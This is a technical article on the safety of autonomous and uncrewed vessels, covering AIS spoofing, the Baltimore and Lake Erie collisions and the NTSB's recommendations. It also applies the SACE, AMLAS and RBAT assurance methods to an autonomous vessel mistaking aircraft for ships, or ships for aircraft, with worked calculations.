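Even when AIS and radar agree on a ship's position, its identity may be wrong. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Scientific study fuses multiple data sources to advance global understanding*, AIS can transmit a false name, type or location. Few figures exist for how often the ship type is wrong, but there is some evidence about other parts of a ship's identity. In UKMTO's August breakdown, nine of about 60 ships passing through Hormuz had a flag marked as false. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that were probably falsifying their own positions, depending on how strictly they counted. They also found ships reusing the identity numbers of sanctioned vessels.

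A false ship type can affect which vessel must give way, unlike a false flag. Radar cannot correct a false type. A camera could, for example by showing a trawler's nets on a ship whose AIS type is "cargo", but only if its software is designed to identify types. NavEYE's is not, and the Hamburg system that Gülsoylu and colleagues built also has a single "vessel" class. They considered it redundant for the detector to identify types because matched AIS messages supply them. Even with fixed cameras, their system got only 85% of matches right, so some ships would receive a neighbour's type. They suggest using the method to label training images automatically, which would pass both false AIS types and matching errors on to any classifier trained on those images.

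## Two collisions with small craft: Baltimore and Lake Erie

False AIS tracks are dangerous because software steers by them, but in two collisions in US waters the autonomous or uncrewed vessel could not steer away from any contact. In Baltimore, an autonomous vessel under test collided with a rowing scull. On Lake Erie, a motor boat ran over a small research USV that was holding its position. The published findings point to a look-out that was switched off, missing or inattentive, so neither collision is evidence that software misclassified a contact.

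### Baltimore: collision avoidance switched off

According to the US Coast Guard's findings of 27 January 2026, the vessel in Baltimore was running with its collision-avoidance function disabled. With that function off, the software's label for the scull could affect the steering only if a person read it and acted on it. The collision therefore provides very little evidence about how well the classifier worked.

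A test team can have sound reasons for switching off automatic avoidance, such as measuring how well the vessel follows a planned route. A person then has to take over the look-out, which adds delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a vessel making 15 knots meets a scull head-on at 7 knots, so that they close at about 11 metres per second, and the software detects the scull at 300 metres. If the software needs 3 seconds to confirm the track and can steer, the vessel starts to turn with about 266 metres left. If the software only shows the contact on a screen, and the operator needs another 12 seconds to notice it, look up and take control, about 130 metres remain. If the operator looks away for half a minute, the vessel reaches the scull before they can react.

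The rower cannot easily make up for this, because a sculler faces the stern and has to turn round to see ahead. A racing single is also about 8 metres long but only about 30 centimetres wide, so little is visible from ahead or astern apart from the rower and the oars.

Even if the software correctly identified a scull, the COLREGs would not settle whether a motor vessel or the scull should keep clear, unless one was overtaking the other. A rowing boat is neither a power-driven vessel nor a sailing vessel under the rules. Rule 18 does not list it, and the crossing and head-on rules cover only power-driven vessels. The US Inland Navigation Rules, which apply in Baltimore harbour and on the US side of Lake Erie, are the same on these points. The software would have to rely on the general duties to judge the risk and act as a careful seaman would. Because the rower faces backwards, that normally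 means keeping well away.

### Lake Erie: the collision

The research craft on Lake Erie was a SeaTrac SP-48, a solar-powered boat 15.7 feet (4.8 metres) long that belonged to NOAA. It was collecting water samples in an area with toxic algal blooms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, released its report on 27 October 2026.

On 10 August 2024 the craft was about six miles east-southeast of Monroe, Michigan, in what its operators called "adapted hold" mode. In this mode it returned to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) away (Schuler, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, 2026). A remote pilot was monitoring it from his home. Its navigation cameras were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*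 (2026).

At about 19:12, in daylight, a 45-foot (14-metre) motor boat hit the USV at about 20 knots. The motor boat heeled over abruptly and threw its operator to the deck, but he reached the throttles and stopped the boat. The USV had jammed in the starboard propeller pod and was still stuck there when a tow brought both boats in. The operator had minor injuries. NOAA lost the USV, worth about $186,000, and the motor boat had about $100,000 in damage.

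Two days later, the Coast Guard was asking about the craft's lighting and its collision-avoidance system, according to NOAA's first notice of the accident (NOAA, 2024). On collision avoidance, the NTSB reported that the craft "could not calculate decisions regarding navigation or operational action". It could hold a position but could not assess traffic or move out of the way by itself. No classifier failed, because the craft had no function that could have used a classifier's output to avoid the boat.

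### Why the motor boat's operator saw nothing

The motor boat's operator had six decades of boating experience but never saw what he hit. Only about a foot (0.3 metres) of the USV's hull showed above the water, and the waves were about three feet (0.9 metres) high.

A simple calculation shows how much the waves could hide. Measure all heights from the average water level. Let the top of the hull be at height z, the crest of the nearest wave towards the observer at height c and horizontal distance x from the hull, and the observer's eye at height E. The observer can see the top of the hull over that crest only from within the distance

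R = x (E − z) / (c − z)

Suppose the waves are 14 metres long and the craft is in a trough. The top of the hull is then 0.15 metres below the average level, and the crest is 0.45 metres above it and 7 metres away. For an eye 3 metres up,

R = 7 × 3.15 / 0.6 = 37 metres

which a boat at 20 knots covers in under four seconds. In two-foot waves of the same length, the height that an early account gave, the distance is about 70 metres, or seven seconds. The hull comes into view from much further away each time a crest lifts it, so the operator had more chances than these figures suggest. But each glimpse would have lasted a second or two and shown a strip of hull a foot high. A camera would have struggled too. On NavEYE's, a foot of hull is about one pixel high at 500 metres.

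The SP-48's operators were unsure whether it would show up on radar, and the NTSB concluded that its fibreglass hull would probably reflect little radar energy. Crewed craft can have the same problem. A 2023 NTSB report on a collision between a cutter and a small boat had already identified radar detection of small vessels as a safety issue. The SP-48 also could not sound a warning.

The accounts differ on whether AIS would have revealed the USV to nearby boats. Marine Industry News' *Collision between a boat and uncrewed vessel raises safety concerns* quotes a sheriff's lieutenant who said that the USV was broadcasting its position, and The Maritime Executive reports that AIS would have revealed it. Schuler writes that the AIS equipment typical of pleasure boats in the area was unlikely to detect it. Most likely, the USV was broadcasting, but few nearby boats could display the signal. The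 broadcasts may also have been infrequent. Many small craft carry the simpler Class B transmitter, which reports only every three minutes when the boat is nearly still. If the SP-48 had one, a boat at 20 knots could have covered a nautical mile between reports.

Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, reports that the motor boat had no AIS, that its radar mast was folded down, and that the operator was monitoring neither a chart display nor the VHF radio. The Maritime Executive notes that a boat of that size was not required to have this equipment running. The look-out duty in Rule 5 still applied, and a folded radar is arguably an available means of look-out. Given the NTSB's view of the hull, though, raising the mast might have changed nothing. An AIS receiver was the only equipment that would probably have helped.

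The NTSB instead emphasized the craft's role, finding that its "visual, electronic, and auditory perceptibility were inadequate" for an area that pleasure boats regularly crossed.

### A pilot who checked every 20 minutes

NOAA said soon after the collision that the craft was "sitting in place as planned" and that staff monitored it every 20 minutes. The NTSB called the monitoring passive and insufficient for such a busy area.

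A boat at 20 knots covers 6.7 nautical miles in 20 minutes. If the cameras were working and the pilot could recognise an approaching boat 1 nautical mile away, it would be inside that distance for only 3 minutes before it arrived, so a brief check at a random moment in the 20 minutes would have a 15% chance of falling in that time. With the cameras off and no AIS on the motor boat, the pilot would probably not have seen it even by checking during those 3 minutes.

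The craft needed only a short warning. At an illustrative speed of 3 knots, it would have moved 50 metres in about 32 seconds, while the motor boat covered about 330 metres. A camera and a simple alarm for anything large on a steady bearing might have given enough warning without identifying the boat's type. The craft would still have needed permission to leave its station, or a pilot ready to move it.

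Lieutenant Brennan Suffern of the US Coast Guard, cited by Marine Industry News, argued before the collision that the look-out rule requires someone to be physically present, which would make remote monitoring alone unlawful. Rule 5 requires a vessel to keep a look-out "by sight and hearing" but does not say where the person keeping it must be, and the NTSB's recommendations assume that remote monitoring can be adequate if it suits the craft. The SP-48 would have broken the rule on either reading, because nobody was watching or listening on board or through its cameras.

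### The six recommendations

Swanson lists the NTSB's recommendations by recipient:

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| U.S. Coast Guard | Set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including visibility and collision avoidance |
| U.S. Coast Guard | Put those standards into federal regulations |
| NOAA | Require its uncrewed vessels to be visible enough to other boaters where they operate |
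| NOAA | Test whether other boaters can detect them |
| NOAA | Match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location |
| SeaTrac Systems | Redesign the SP-48, as far as practicable, to make it easier to see |

Four of the six deal at least partly with how well other people can perceive the USV. This fits the accident, since only the motor boat had somebody at the controls. The detection tests may prove the most useful, because the operators did not know how the craft looked on radar, and the tests would measure the distance at which others can detect it. NOAA would have to run them in waves and with the kinds of boat that use the area, since a test in flat water from the bridge of a research ship would have made the SP-48 seem easier to detect than it was.

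The pilot had to provide all of the SP-48's look-out. The word "autonomous" and the vessel's ability to return to its waypoints without help could make it seem to need little attention, and the monitoring recommendation addresses that mistake.

The recommendations to the Coast Guard may take longest. Its circular on best practice for uncrewed vessels dates from September 2020 and a related internal instruction from July 2021, both as drafts. Swanson quotes the NTSB as writing that the Coast Guard had published neither by the time of the report. (Certification rules elsewhere have moved faster.)

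The Coast Guard's own drones on the Great Lakes are very different from the SP-48. In a news release, U.S. Coast Guard (2026) described the sail-assisted craft it planned to use from May to October 2026 as "highly visible". It said they had radar, cameras and collision-avoidance software, and that people would monitor them around the clock and could take control. As described, the craft would address most of the NTSB's criticisms, but the release gives no detection distances.

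### A "drifting" craft that began to move

Crews of larger ships have the same trouble with small uncrewed craft. CHIRP Maritime, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports from seafarers, published one from a large vessel that met two such craft within an hour in the North Atlantic. The reporter says in *Collision Regulations and autonomous maritime vessels* that the ship detected both by radar and AIS at 7 nautical miles, but that they were hard to see even in mild conditions. Small USVs evidently vary greatly in how well they show up on radar.

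The first craft was directly ahead, and the ship passed it with a CPA of about half a nautical mile. About 45 minutes later, the ship encountered the second, which the crew judged to be drifting. Its CPA was 0.2 nautical miles to starboard, so the ship turned to port to increase this to between 0.4 and 0.5. As the ship approached, the craft sped up to about 5 knots and began to cross the ship's bow at close range, so the ship had to turn again immediately.

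Everyone on the bridge knew a vessel was there and roughly where it was. The crew either misjudged what it was doing, or judged it correctly and then found that this had changed. Such a change gives little warning. Suppose the ship is heading north at 15 knots, and the craft is stationary 1.35 nautical miles ahead and 0.45 to the east. The CPA is 0.45 nautical miles. If the craft then starts west at 5 knots, the relative velocity becomes (−5, −15) knots, the CPA falls to zero and the TCPA is 5.4 minutes. With these figures, the turn to port made matters worse. Had the ship stayed on a track 0.2 nautical miles from the craft, the same move would have taken the craft across the bow with a CPA of about 0.24 nautical miles.

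The report does not explain the craft's burst of speed. The craft may have been following its planned route, trying to avoid the ship, or holding station, as the SP-48 was. From a distance, a craft holding station appears to drift until it reaches the edge of its circle and motors back. An autonomous ship could make the same error as the crew if its software classified a nearly stationary contact as "drifting" and its planner then assumed that the contact would stay put. The label would correctly describe the last few minutes but poorly predict what the craft would do next. It also would not change the craft's legal position, since a vessel that is stopped but not anchored, moored or aground still counts as under way.

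CHIRP advises crews to apply the collision rules to uncrewed craft as they would to any other vessel, and not to pass closer because the craft is small. It also tells them to call the craft by VHF if they are unsure what it will do, since a remote operator has to keep a look-out and should answer. Calling is sensible, but a pilot who checks only every 20 minutes may not answer until the ship has passed.

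In another case the crew did not detect the craft at all. CHIRP Maritime's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes how a boat carrying workers near a wind farm hit a low-lying USV while heading into the sun's reflection. The USV sank immediately, and the crew boat reached port but needed significant repairs. CHIRP thought glare was probably the main cause, but it questioned whether the crew had been watching radar and AIS and said they should have slowed down. It also acknowledged that the USV may have been hard to see on radar.

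CHIRP writes that USVs must transmit AIS, as crewed vessels do. The international carriage rule does not by itself cover craft this small, so a duty to transmit would have to come from national rules or permit terms. A broadcast would have helped only if the crew boat was displaying it, and the motor boat on Lake Erie was not displaying AIS broadcasts.

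## A safety argument for contact classification

The Lake Erie investigators worked backwards from an accident, but the developer of an autonomous vessel has to show before it sails that it will handle its contacts acceptably. The usual way to do this is with a safety case. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Test results are part of the evidence, but the developer also has to explain why good results mean that the vessel will be safe at sea.

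Two methods from the University of York help developers build such arguments. SACE covers a whole autonomous system, and AMLAS covers machine-learning components. A European method, RBAT, rates the risks of autonomous ships. None of the three deals specifically with aircraft, so the worked argument below applies them to that problem.

### BOAUT: support from shore

The BOAUT project (Boundaries Of AUTonomy) examined whether an onshore monitoring centre could help assure that autonomous ships operate as safely as crewed ones. According to University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)*, the researchers studied how operators ashore can detect and diagnose a ship's hazardous deviations in time to act. KTH's *Assuring autonomous ships can operate as safely as manned ships* lists KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Carmenta, Undheim Systems and Vindö Marin as the partners and the Assuring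 Autonomy International Programme as the funder.

Classification errors are hard to diagnose because autonomous ships are designed to deviate from their plans whenever they detect a hazard. If a ship turns to starboard for a helicopter it has classified as a vessel, the operator sees the same turn and the same symbol as in an ordinary head-on meeting. To recognise the mistake, the operator needs the camera picture or the original AIS message, and needs it quickly, since the helicopter in the earlier example arrived in 2.3 minutes.

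A ship that mistakes a yacht for an airborne contact and discards it continues on its planned course, so this error is harder to notice from shore than the reverse. An operator who checks only unexpected manoeuvres would catch some airborne contacts misclassified as vessels but would miss every vessel discarded as airborne.

### SACE: the whole system

SACE has eight stages, which developers repeat as the design changes. The last column below applies each stage to airborne contacts.

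| Stage | What the developer does | Example for airborne contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Defines what the system does by itself, where, and in which scenarios | Lists hovering helicopters, low drones and landing seaplanes separately |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Analyses each decision the system can make | Considers a turn made for a helicopter with a ferry nearby |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Sets requirements for the behaviour of the whole system | Limits which manoeuvres the vessel may make for a doubtful contact |
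| 4. Safety requirements | Breaks these down for each subsystem and component | Requires the AIS decoder to keep the altitude |
| 5. Design | Justifies the design against the requirements | Shows that altitude reaches the software that chooses the course |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Finds and manages failures that the design could introduce | Finds that two height checks share one tilt sensor |
| 7. Operation out of context | Plans for leaving the operating conditions | Detects fog, slows down and alerts the operator |
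| 8. Verification | Tests the system and its parts against the requirements | Flies aircraft past the vessel at known heights |

The first stage depends on choosing the right level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose operating conditions include "doors", which is too vague because a lidar may not detect a glass door. "Aircraft" is similarly too vague for a vessel, because a helicopter in transit and a drone below camera height defeat different checks. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

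In the second stage, a hazardous scenario consists of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. What the system believes is a possible cause, but it is not part of the scenario. A misclassified helicopter is therefore not a hazard by itself. It becomes one when the vessel turns for the helicopter and into the path of a ship. Hawkins and colleagues find such scenarios by comparing the real situation with the system's belief for each possible decision, which for a contact ahead gives:

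| Real contact | Software's belief | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | Aircraft | Hold course | Safe if the water below is clear |
| Helicopter | Vessel | Turn | Hazardous if another ship is near |
| Helicopter | Vessel | Slow down | Usually safe, but may obstruct a ship astern |
| Yacht | Vessel | Keep clear | Safe |
| Yacht | Aircraft | Hold course | Hazardous, possible collision |
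| Yacht | Unknown | Slow down | Usually safe, and leaves time to identify it |

SACE leaves it to others to decide how safe is safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission public consultation on self-driving cars, in which none of the three proposed comparisons with human drivers won majority support. Rajabally and Wylie, in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, write that the widely adopted standard for autonomous ships is to be as safe as a human crew. They consider this less demanding than the usual engineering standard, which is to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, but potentially harder to prove.

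### AMLAS: the part that learns

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the six stages of AMLAS to a road-sign detector. For a vessel's image classifier, the same stages would work as follows.

In the first stage, the developer defines the classifier's role in the vessel and the conditions in which it must be safe. The second stage turns the vessel's safety requirements into measurable ones for the classifier, such as "never label a boat over 5 metres long as airborne within 1 nautical mile". The third covers the images for training and testing. These images largely replace the written specification of ordinary software, so if none of them show hovering helicopters, the specification in effect omits them.

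In the fourth stage, the developer trains and selects the model. In the fifth, the developer tests it on images not used in training, and failures may lead to new requirements or more data. In the sixth, the developer checks that the classifier still meets the vessel's safety requirements after installation. AMLAS is mainly for models that finish learning before use, as the Mayflower's did.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish a claim about safety from one about performance, because safety depends on the system around the component and on where it operates. In their road example, the software reads a sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place, so the car stops on the main carriageway for a sign that applies only to cars leaving the motorway. A vessel makes a similar error if it correctly identifies a helicopter in the camera image but attaches the label to the echo of a ship on the same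 bearing.

### RBAT: severity and mitigation

The Norwegian classification society DNV developed the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) between 2020 and 2024 for the European Maritime Safety Agency, which intended it to help national authorities assess early designs for autonomous ships. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session of the International Maritime Organization's Maritime Safety Committee*, drafted for a 2023 meeting, proposed RBAT for international use.

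Most risk methods multiply or cross-tabulate an event's likelihood and severity. Hoem and Kvinnesland (2025), in *RBAT Part 3 Method development*, explain why RBAT does not estimate the likelihood of failures. A mistake in a specification or program is usually present from the start and stays hidden until particular circumstances expose it, so it has no failure rate that engineers can measure as they would for a pump.

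RBAT instead compares the severity of the worst outcome with the strength of the measures that would prevent it. The current version also includes exposure, meaning how often the vessel is in a situation where the accident could happen. Assessors follow 19 steps to work through the vessel's functions, the ways each could go wrong, the possible accidents and the measures against them. The table shows how *RBAT Method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) rates those measures. Built-in fault handling means a function can detect and recover from some of its own failures.

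| Independent measures that work whatever the cause | Rating with built-in fault handling | Rating without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Moderate | Low |
| 1 | Medium | Moderate |
| 2 | High | Medium |
| 3 | Very high | High |
| 4 | Extremely high | Very high |

The independence rule is the strictest part of the method. For navigation errors, assessors may count only as many measures as there are independent ways of detecting the problem. In one example, Kvinnesland and colleagues propose three measures against a missing voyage plan but count only two, because the first and third might fail from the same cause.

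RBAT's standard list of accidents includes hitting a flying object, but its list of situations that make accidents possible contains nothing that flies. It covers ships, pleasure craft, swimmers and floating objects. Assessors can add aircraft to the list, but they have to think of doing so themselves.

### Worked argument: an airborne contact treated as a vessel

The following argument is for an imaginary autonomous survey vessel that travels at 10 knots. It has AIS, radar and a camera 10 metres above the water, and an operator ashore can view the camera picture. All the limits are illustrative.

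**Operating conditions.** The vessel works in coastal waters by day, in waves of up to 2 metres and visibility of at least 3 nautical miles. It shares the area with ferries, yachts, helicopters, drones, gulls and an occasional seaplane. The developer can exclude fog from the operating conditions because the vessel can detect it and slow down, but excluding seaplanes would not help because the vessel cannot predict when one will land.

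In one hazardous scenario, the vessel is heading north and a helicopter ahead is flying towards it. A ferry 0.4 nautical miles to the east and 0.5 to the south is overtaking at 15 knots and will pass 0.4 nautical miles away. The software misclassifies the helicopter as a ship approaching head-on and turns the vessel 30 degrees to starboard. The ferry's velocity relative to the vessel changes from (0, 5) to about (−5, 6.3) knots. Its CPA falls to about 10 metres, with a TCPA of less than five minutes.

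**Safety requirements.** Two requirements address this scenario:

1. When a contact may be airborne, the vessel shall make only manoeuvres that keep it at least 0.3 nautical miles from every confirmed vessel.
2. When the vessel has confirmed that a contact is airborne, it shall continue to track the contact but shall not give way to it.

Both describe what the vessel does rather than how well the classifier works, as SACE recommends at this level. The first protects the ferry even if the helicopter's label is wrong.

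If the software cannot tell whether the contact is airborne, the vessel performs a fallback manoeuvre: it keeps its course, slows to 4 knots and alerts the operator. The ferry still passes at 0.4 nautical miles, because the two are on parallel courses. Slowing departs from the vessel's duty to hold its speed while the ferry overtakes, but it is much less dangerous than the turn.

The manoeuvre also works if the contact is a real ship, 5 nautical miles ahead and approaching at 12 knots. After about five and a half minutes, the ferry is half a nautical mile ahead of the vessel and drawing away. The vessel can then turn to starboard, 13 minutes before it would meet the ship.

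**Claims and evidence.** The top claim is that treating an airborne contact as a vessel will not lead to a collision in these operating conditions. It rests on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions include the aircraft that the vessel will meet | Flight records and a log of sightings on the route | A new drone delivery service |
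| AIS data from aircraft reaches the course-planning software intact | Messages with known speeds and altitudes, sent through the whole system | A software update that drops the altitude |
| The vessel recognises most helicopters without AIS | Flights past the vessel at measured heights | A label matched to the wrong echo |
| The fallback is safe whether or not the contact is airborne | Simulations and sea trials with ships nearby | Traffic too dense for any safe manoeuvre |
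| The vessel notices when its checks stop working | Tests with a covered camera and false tilt readings | A tilt error that grows slowly |

The third column matters as much as the second because a reviewer cannot easily find the weak point if the developer lists only supporting evidence.

While the vessel is under way, its software checks a contact's speed from successive AIS positions and its height from the radar's range and the camera's angle, as described earlier. A half-degree error in the vessel's measured tilt changes the calculated height by 0.87% of the range, so the calculated height of a helicopter flying at 150 metres stays above 50 metres out to about 11 kilometres. In practice the camera's resolution sets a shorter limit, because a 20-metre helicopter at that distance is only about three pixels wide on NavEYE's camera.

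The check is much weaker for a drone 5 metres above the water. The drone has to be within about 230 metres for its calculated height to stay above 3 metres, which would distinguish it from a boat on a wave. The vessel covers that distance in 45 seconds. For low drones, the argument therefore depends almost entirely on the fallback.

**Residual risk.** The vessel may still slow down unnecessarily, and a ship close astern may have to avoid it. In dense traffic there may be no manoeuvre that satisfies the first requirement. The developer could exclude such waters from the operating conditions or require an operator to take control there.

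RBAT gives a rough rating of the same hazard. If an aircraft comes close enough to matter on one voyage in 20, exposure is medium. A collision with a ferry could kill several people, so severity is catastrophic, the highest of five levels. The speed check counts as built-in fault handling. The height check and the operator's view depend on the same camera, so they count as one independent measure, and mitigation is medium instead of high. A receiver for aircraft broadcasts would help with many helicopters but would not count as a measure that works whatever the cause, because most small drones do not transmit.

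Kvinnesland and colleagues write that when RBAT rates a risk as medium, assessors should compare it with the same situation on a ship with a normal crew. Here the comparison is unfavourable to the autonomous vessel, because an officer on the bridge can usually recognise a helicopter at a glance.

### The reverse error: a vessel discarded as airborne

The hazardous scenario is that the vessel holds its course towards a yacht because its software has removed the yacht from the collision calculation. The main requirement is that the vessel shall not discard a contact on the evidence of one sensor. The software needs two independent indications of height and must keep checking whether the contact has landed or has something beneath it.

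The evidence should come from cases likely to fool the filters, such as a boat lifted above the horizon by a wave, a seaplane landing and a liferaft under a hovering helicopter. If the indications conflict, the vessel keeps the contact in the collision calculation and slows down. The remaining risk is greatest for the liferaft, because its echo may be impossible to separate from the helicopter's.

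The two arguments pull against each other. A filter that removes more aircraft will usually remove more vessels too. If p is the probability that a contact is airborne, C_v is the harm from discarding a real vessel, and C_a is the harm from manoeuvring for an aircraft, discarding the contact causes less expected harm only when

p > C_v / (C_v + C_a)

If discarding a vessel is 1,000 times as harmful, p has to exceed 99.9%. A classifier's confidence score is rarely reliable to that precision, and the earlier shipping container example showed that it can be high for an object that fits no class. This is a strong reason to keep doubtful contacts and use a manoeuvre that is safe whichever label is correct.

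### Why an accurate classifier is not enough

A high accuracy score supports neither claim by itself. If a test has 9,900 images of vessels and 100 of aircraft, a classifier that labels every image a vessel scores 99% without recognising any aircraft. Reporting accuracy for each class fixes this, but other problems remain.

Accuracy per image is different from accuracy per encounter. If a camera takes one picture a second, a contact in view for ten minutes appears in 600 pictures. An error rate of 1% could mean that each contact has about six wrong labels scattered among its 600 pictures, which the software can easily smooth out. It could also mean that one contact in 100 has the wrong label for the whole ten minutes. The score is the same in both cases, but only the second is likely to cause a collision.

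A score from close-up pictures can hide poor recognition at long range, as can a score from image sets that leave out small objects. If a vessel travelling at 10 knots recognises a drifting yacht only at 200 metres, it reaches the yacht 39 seconds later.

The label also has to reach the right track. If the camera detects 98% of contacts, the software matches 83% of them to the correct track (about NavEYE's rate) and the classifier is right 99% of the time, then only

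0.98 × 0.83 × 0.99 = 81%

of contacts end up with a correct label from the camera, assuming that the errors are independent. Raising the classifier's accuracy to 100% would add less than one percentage point.

A mediocre classifier can be acceptable for the same reason. If the vessel makes only manoeuvres that are safe under either label, many classification errors cause no more than a delay. The developer then has to prove that such manoeuvres exist in the waters where the vessel will operate.

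### Unsafe without a broken part

A vessel can also fail when every part works as specified. Suppose that its AIS receiver decodes a helicopter's report, its radar measures the range, and its planning software applies the collision rules, all correctly. If the designers assumed that every contact was a vessel, the autonomous vessel still turns to avoid the helicopter. A self-test would not detect this failure because no part is faulty.

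RBAT calls this a systemic failure, and having no rule for a contact that is not a vessel would be an example. It distinguishes this from a systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in the work, such as a programming error. Reading an aircraft's speed on the wrong scale would be a failure of that kind. Rajabally and Wylie describe a similar idea from self-driving cars, "functional insufficiency", and write that conventional safety work has neglected it by concentrating on faults.

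Backup equipment gives little protection. Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that two identical controllers usually share the same requirements and design, so they respond the same way to unexpected input. A second computer would therefore also turn for the helicopter. Comparing sensors that work on different principles is more useful, as long as the software is programmed to respond when they disagree.

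Testing against the requirements can miss the problem for the same reason. If the requirements don't cover aircraft, the vessel can pass every test. Hawkins and colleagues therefore have developers check the requirements themselves, by comparing the scenarios with data from systems already in use and having people with varied experience review them. A rescue pilot, for example, might notice that the scenarios don't include hovering.

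### How many encounters a claim needs

Sea trials can put a limit on the failure rate, but the numbers are large. If a vessel mishandles a proportion p of its encounters, the chance that it handles n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs enough encounters that a vessel with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

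0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,995

So about 3,000 encounters without a failure are needed. The number rises if failures occur, because the developer has to rule out good luck as the explanation for having so few:

| Failures | Encounters needed to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 7,800 |

The US Navy's vessels had one encounter every 255 nautical miles in the Pacific. At that rate, 2,995 encounters would take about 764,000 nautical miles, or almost nine years for one vessel sailing continuously at 10 knots. If only one encounter in 50 involved an aircraft, testing this argument's main claim would take 38 million nautical miles. Trials in busy waters with hired aircraft would be far quicker but less like normal service.

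A rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially strict either. A vessel that met ten aircraft a week would mishandle one about every two years. How serious that is depends on how often a mishandled encounter leads to a collision.

The encounters also have to be independent, which the Navy's probably were not. If encounters come in groups of m, and the correlation between outcomes within a group is ρ, the required number increases by a factor of about

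1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten encounters per voyage and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the developer needs nearly 8,400 encounters.

The test encounters also have to be representative of those in service. Suppose the vessel's failure rate is 0.1% by day and 5% at night, and a tenth of its encounters in service happen at night. Its overall rate is then 0.59%, almost six times the rate a daytime-only test would measure. This is a good reason for the worked argument to restrict the vessel to daylight. A software update can also invalidate the count, unless the developer can show the change does not affect how the vessel handles contacts.

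Dividing the claim into layers appears to save most of the work. If the classifier is wrong in fewer than 1 in 50 encounters, and the fallback then fails in fewer than 1 in 20 of those, the combined rate is below 1 in 1,000. Supporting the two claims takes 149 and 59 tests without a failure, a total of 208. (The confidence that both are true may be as low as 90%.)

The saving mostly disappears if the developer waits for real errors. If the classifier makes one error in 50 encounters, collecting 59 errors takes about 2,950 encounters. The developer can instead feed the software wrong labels, but those tests may not include the conditions that cause real errors. If glare makes the classifier fail and also disables the height check, the fallback might fail half the time when it is needed. The combined failure rate would then be 1 in 100, ten times the claimed limit.

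### What simulation adds and misses

Simulation makes it practical to test large numbers of encounters. If each encounter lasts 20 minutes, 3,000 of them take 1,000 hours, or ten hours on 100 computers running in real time. A developer can also use simulation to search systematically for failures. Thirty aircraft heights, 24 directions, ten speeds and five sea states give 36,000 combinations, including many that would be dangerous to try at sea.

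Simulation results are evidence only about the parts of the vessel that the simulation includes. The simplest simulations give the planning software the correct position and class of each contact. This tests the manoeuvres but skips the classifier, so it cannot show whether the vessel would recognise a helicopter. Simulated camera images and radar echoes test more of the system, but they contain only the effects that the simulator's developers modelled. For example, a simulator that does not model fading radar echoes will not produce the broken tracks that low aircraft can cause.

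Hawkins and colleagues suggest feeding recorded sensor data into the simulation, which gives the classifier real glare and waves. But a recording does not change in response to the vessel's movements. If the software turns to starboard halfway through, the camera images still show the view from the original course. Recordings are therefore best for testing detection and classification up to the moment the vessel acts.

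Completing 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure is therefore evidence only of how the vessel performs in the simulator. To apply that evidence at sea, the developer has to show that the simulator matches real conditions. One fairly convincing way is to use the simulator to predict the results of a sea trial, including the distance at which the vessel will first recognise each aircraft, and then compare the predictions with the trial. If the simulator predicts 3 kilometres and the trial gives 1, the developer should not rely on the simulator's results for the other 36,000 combinations.

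### Situations nobody foresaw

Hawkins and colleagues accept the objection that no list of scenarios can be complete for a complex, open environment. They write that dangerous scenarios may remain unidentified within the approved operating conditions.

The best reply is to rely on responses that don't require the vessel to identify the object. Slowing down for an unknown contact works for a seaplane, a drifting container or something nobody has thought of. For the same reason, RBAT gives the most credit to measures that work regardless of the cause. But this approach works only for objects the vessel detects. An "unknown" class doesn't help if no sensor registers a low hull between waves, as may happen with a craft like the SP-48.

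Rare events also need attention in proportion to the harm they could do. Rajabally and Wylie argue that developers should not neglect an unlikely event with disastrous consequences merely because it was not reasonably foreseeable. Ranking scenarios only by frequency would put the case of the liferaft under the helicopter near the bottom of the list.

### Sensors that fail together

Safety arguments often multiply the error rates of separate sensors. If radar and camera each miss 1% of boats, multiplying gives a joint rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose, however, that heavy rain falls 5% of the time and that each sensor then misses 20% of boats, with no misses otherwise. Each still misses 1% overall, but together they miss

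0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2%

or 1 in 500, which is 20 times as many. Even this assumes that they fail independently within the rain.

Developers can measure joint failures directly, in the conditions that cause them, and count sensors that share a weakness as one, as RBAT's independence rule does. The vessel can also tighten its own operating limits when conditions worsen. SACE calls this a reduced operating domain, and gives the example of a shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors and continues at low speed. A vessel in heavy rain could likewise slow until it can stop within the distance at which its sensors still detect small boats. To do this, it must detect the rain, so the check on visibility is as important as the sensors it protects.

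### Operators who trust a wrong label

An operator ashore is a safeguard against classification errors, but the system's label can make the operator less likely to notice them. A small white shape looks more like a gull when it is labelled "gull". RBAT lists information that is "expected but incorrect" among the things that prevent people from acting.

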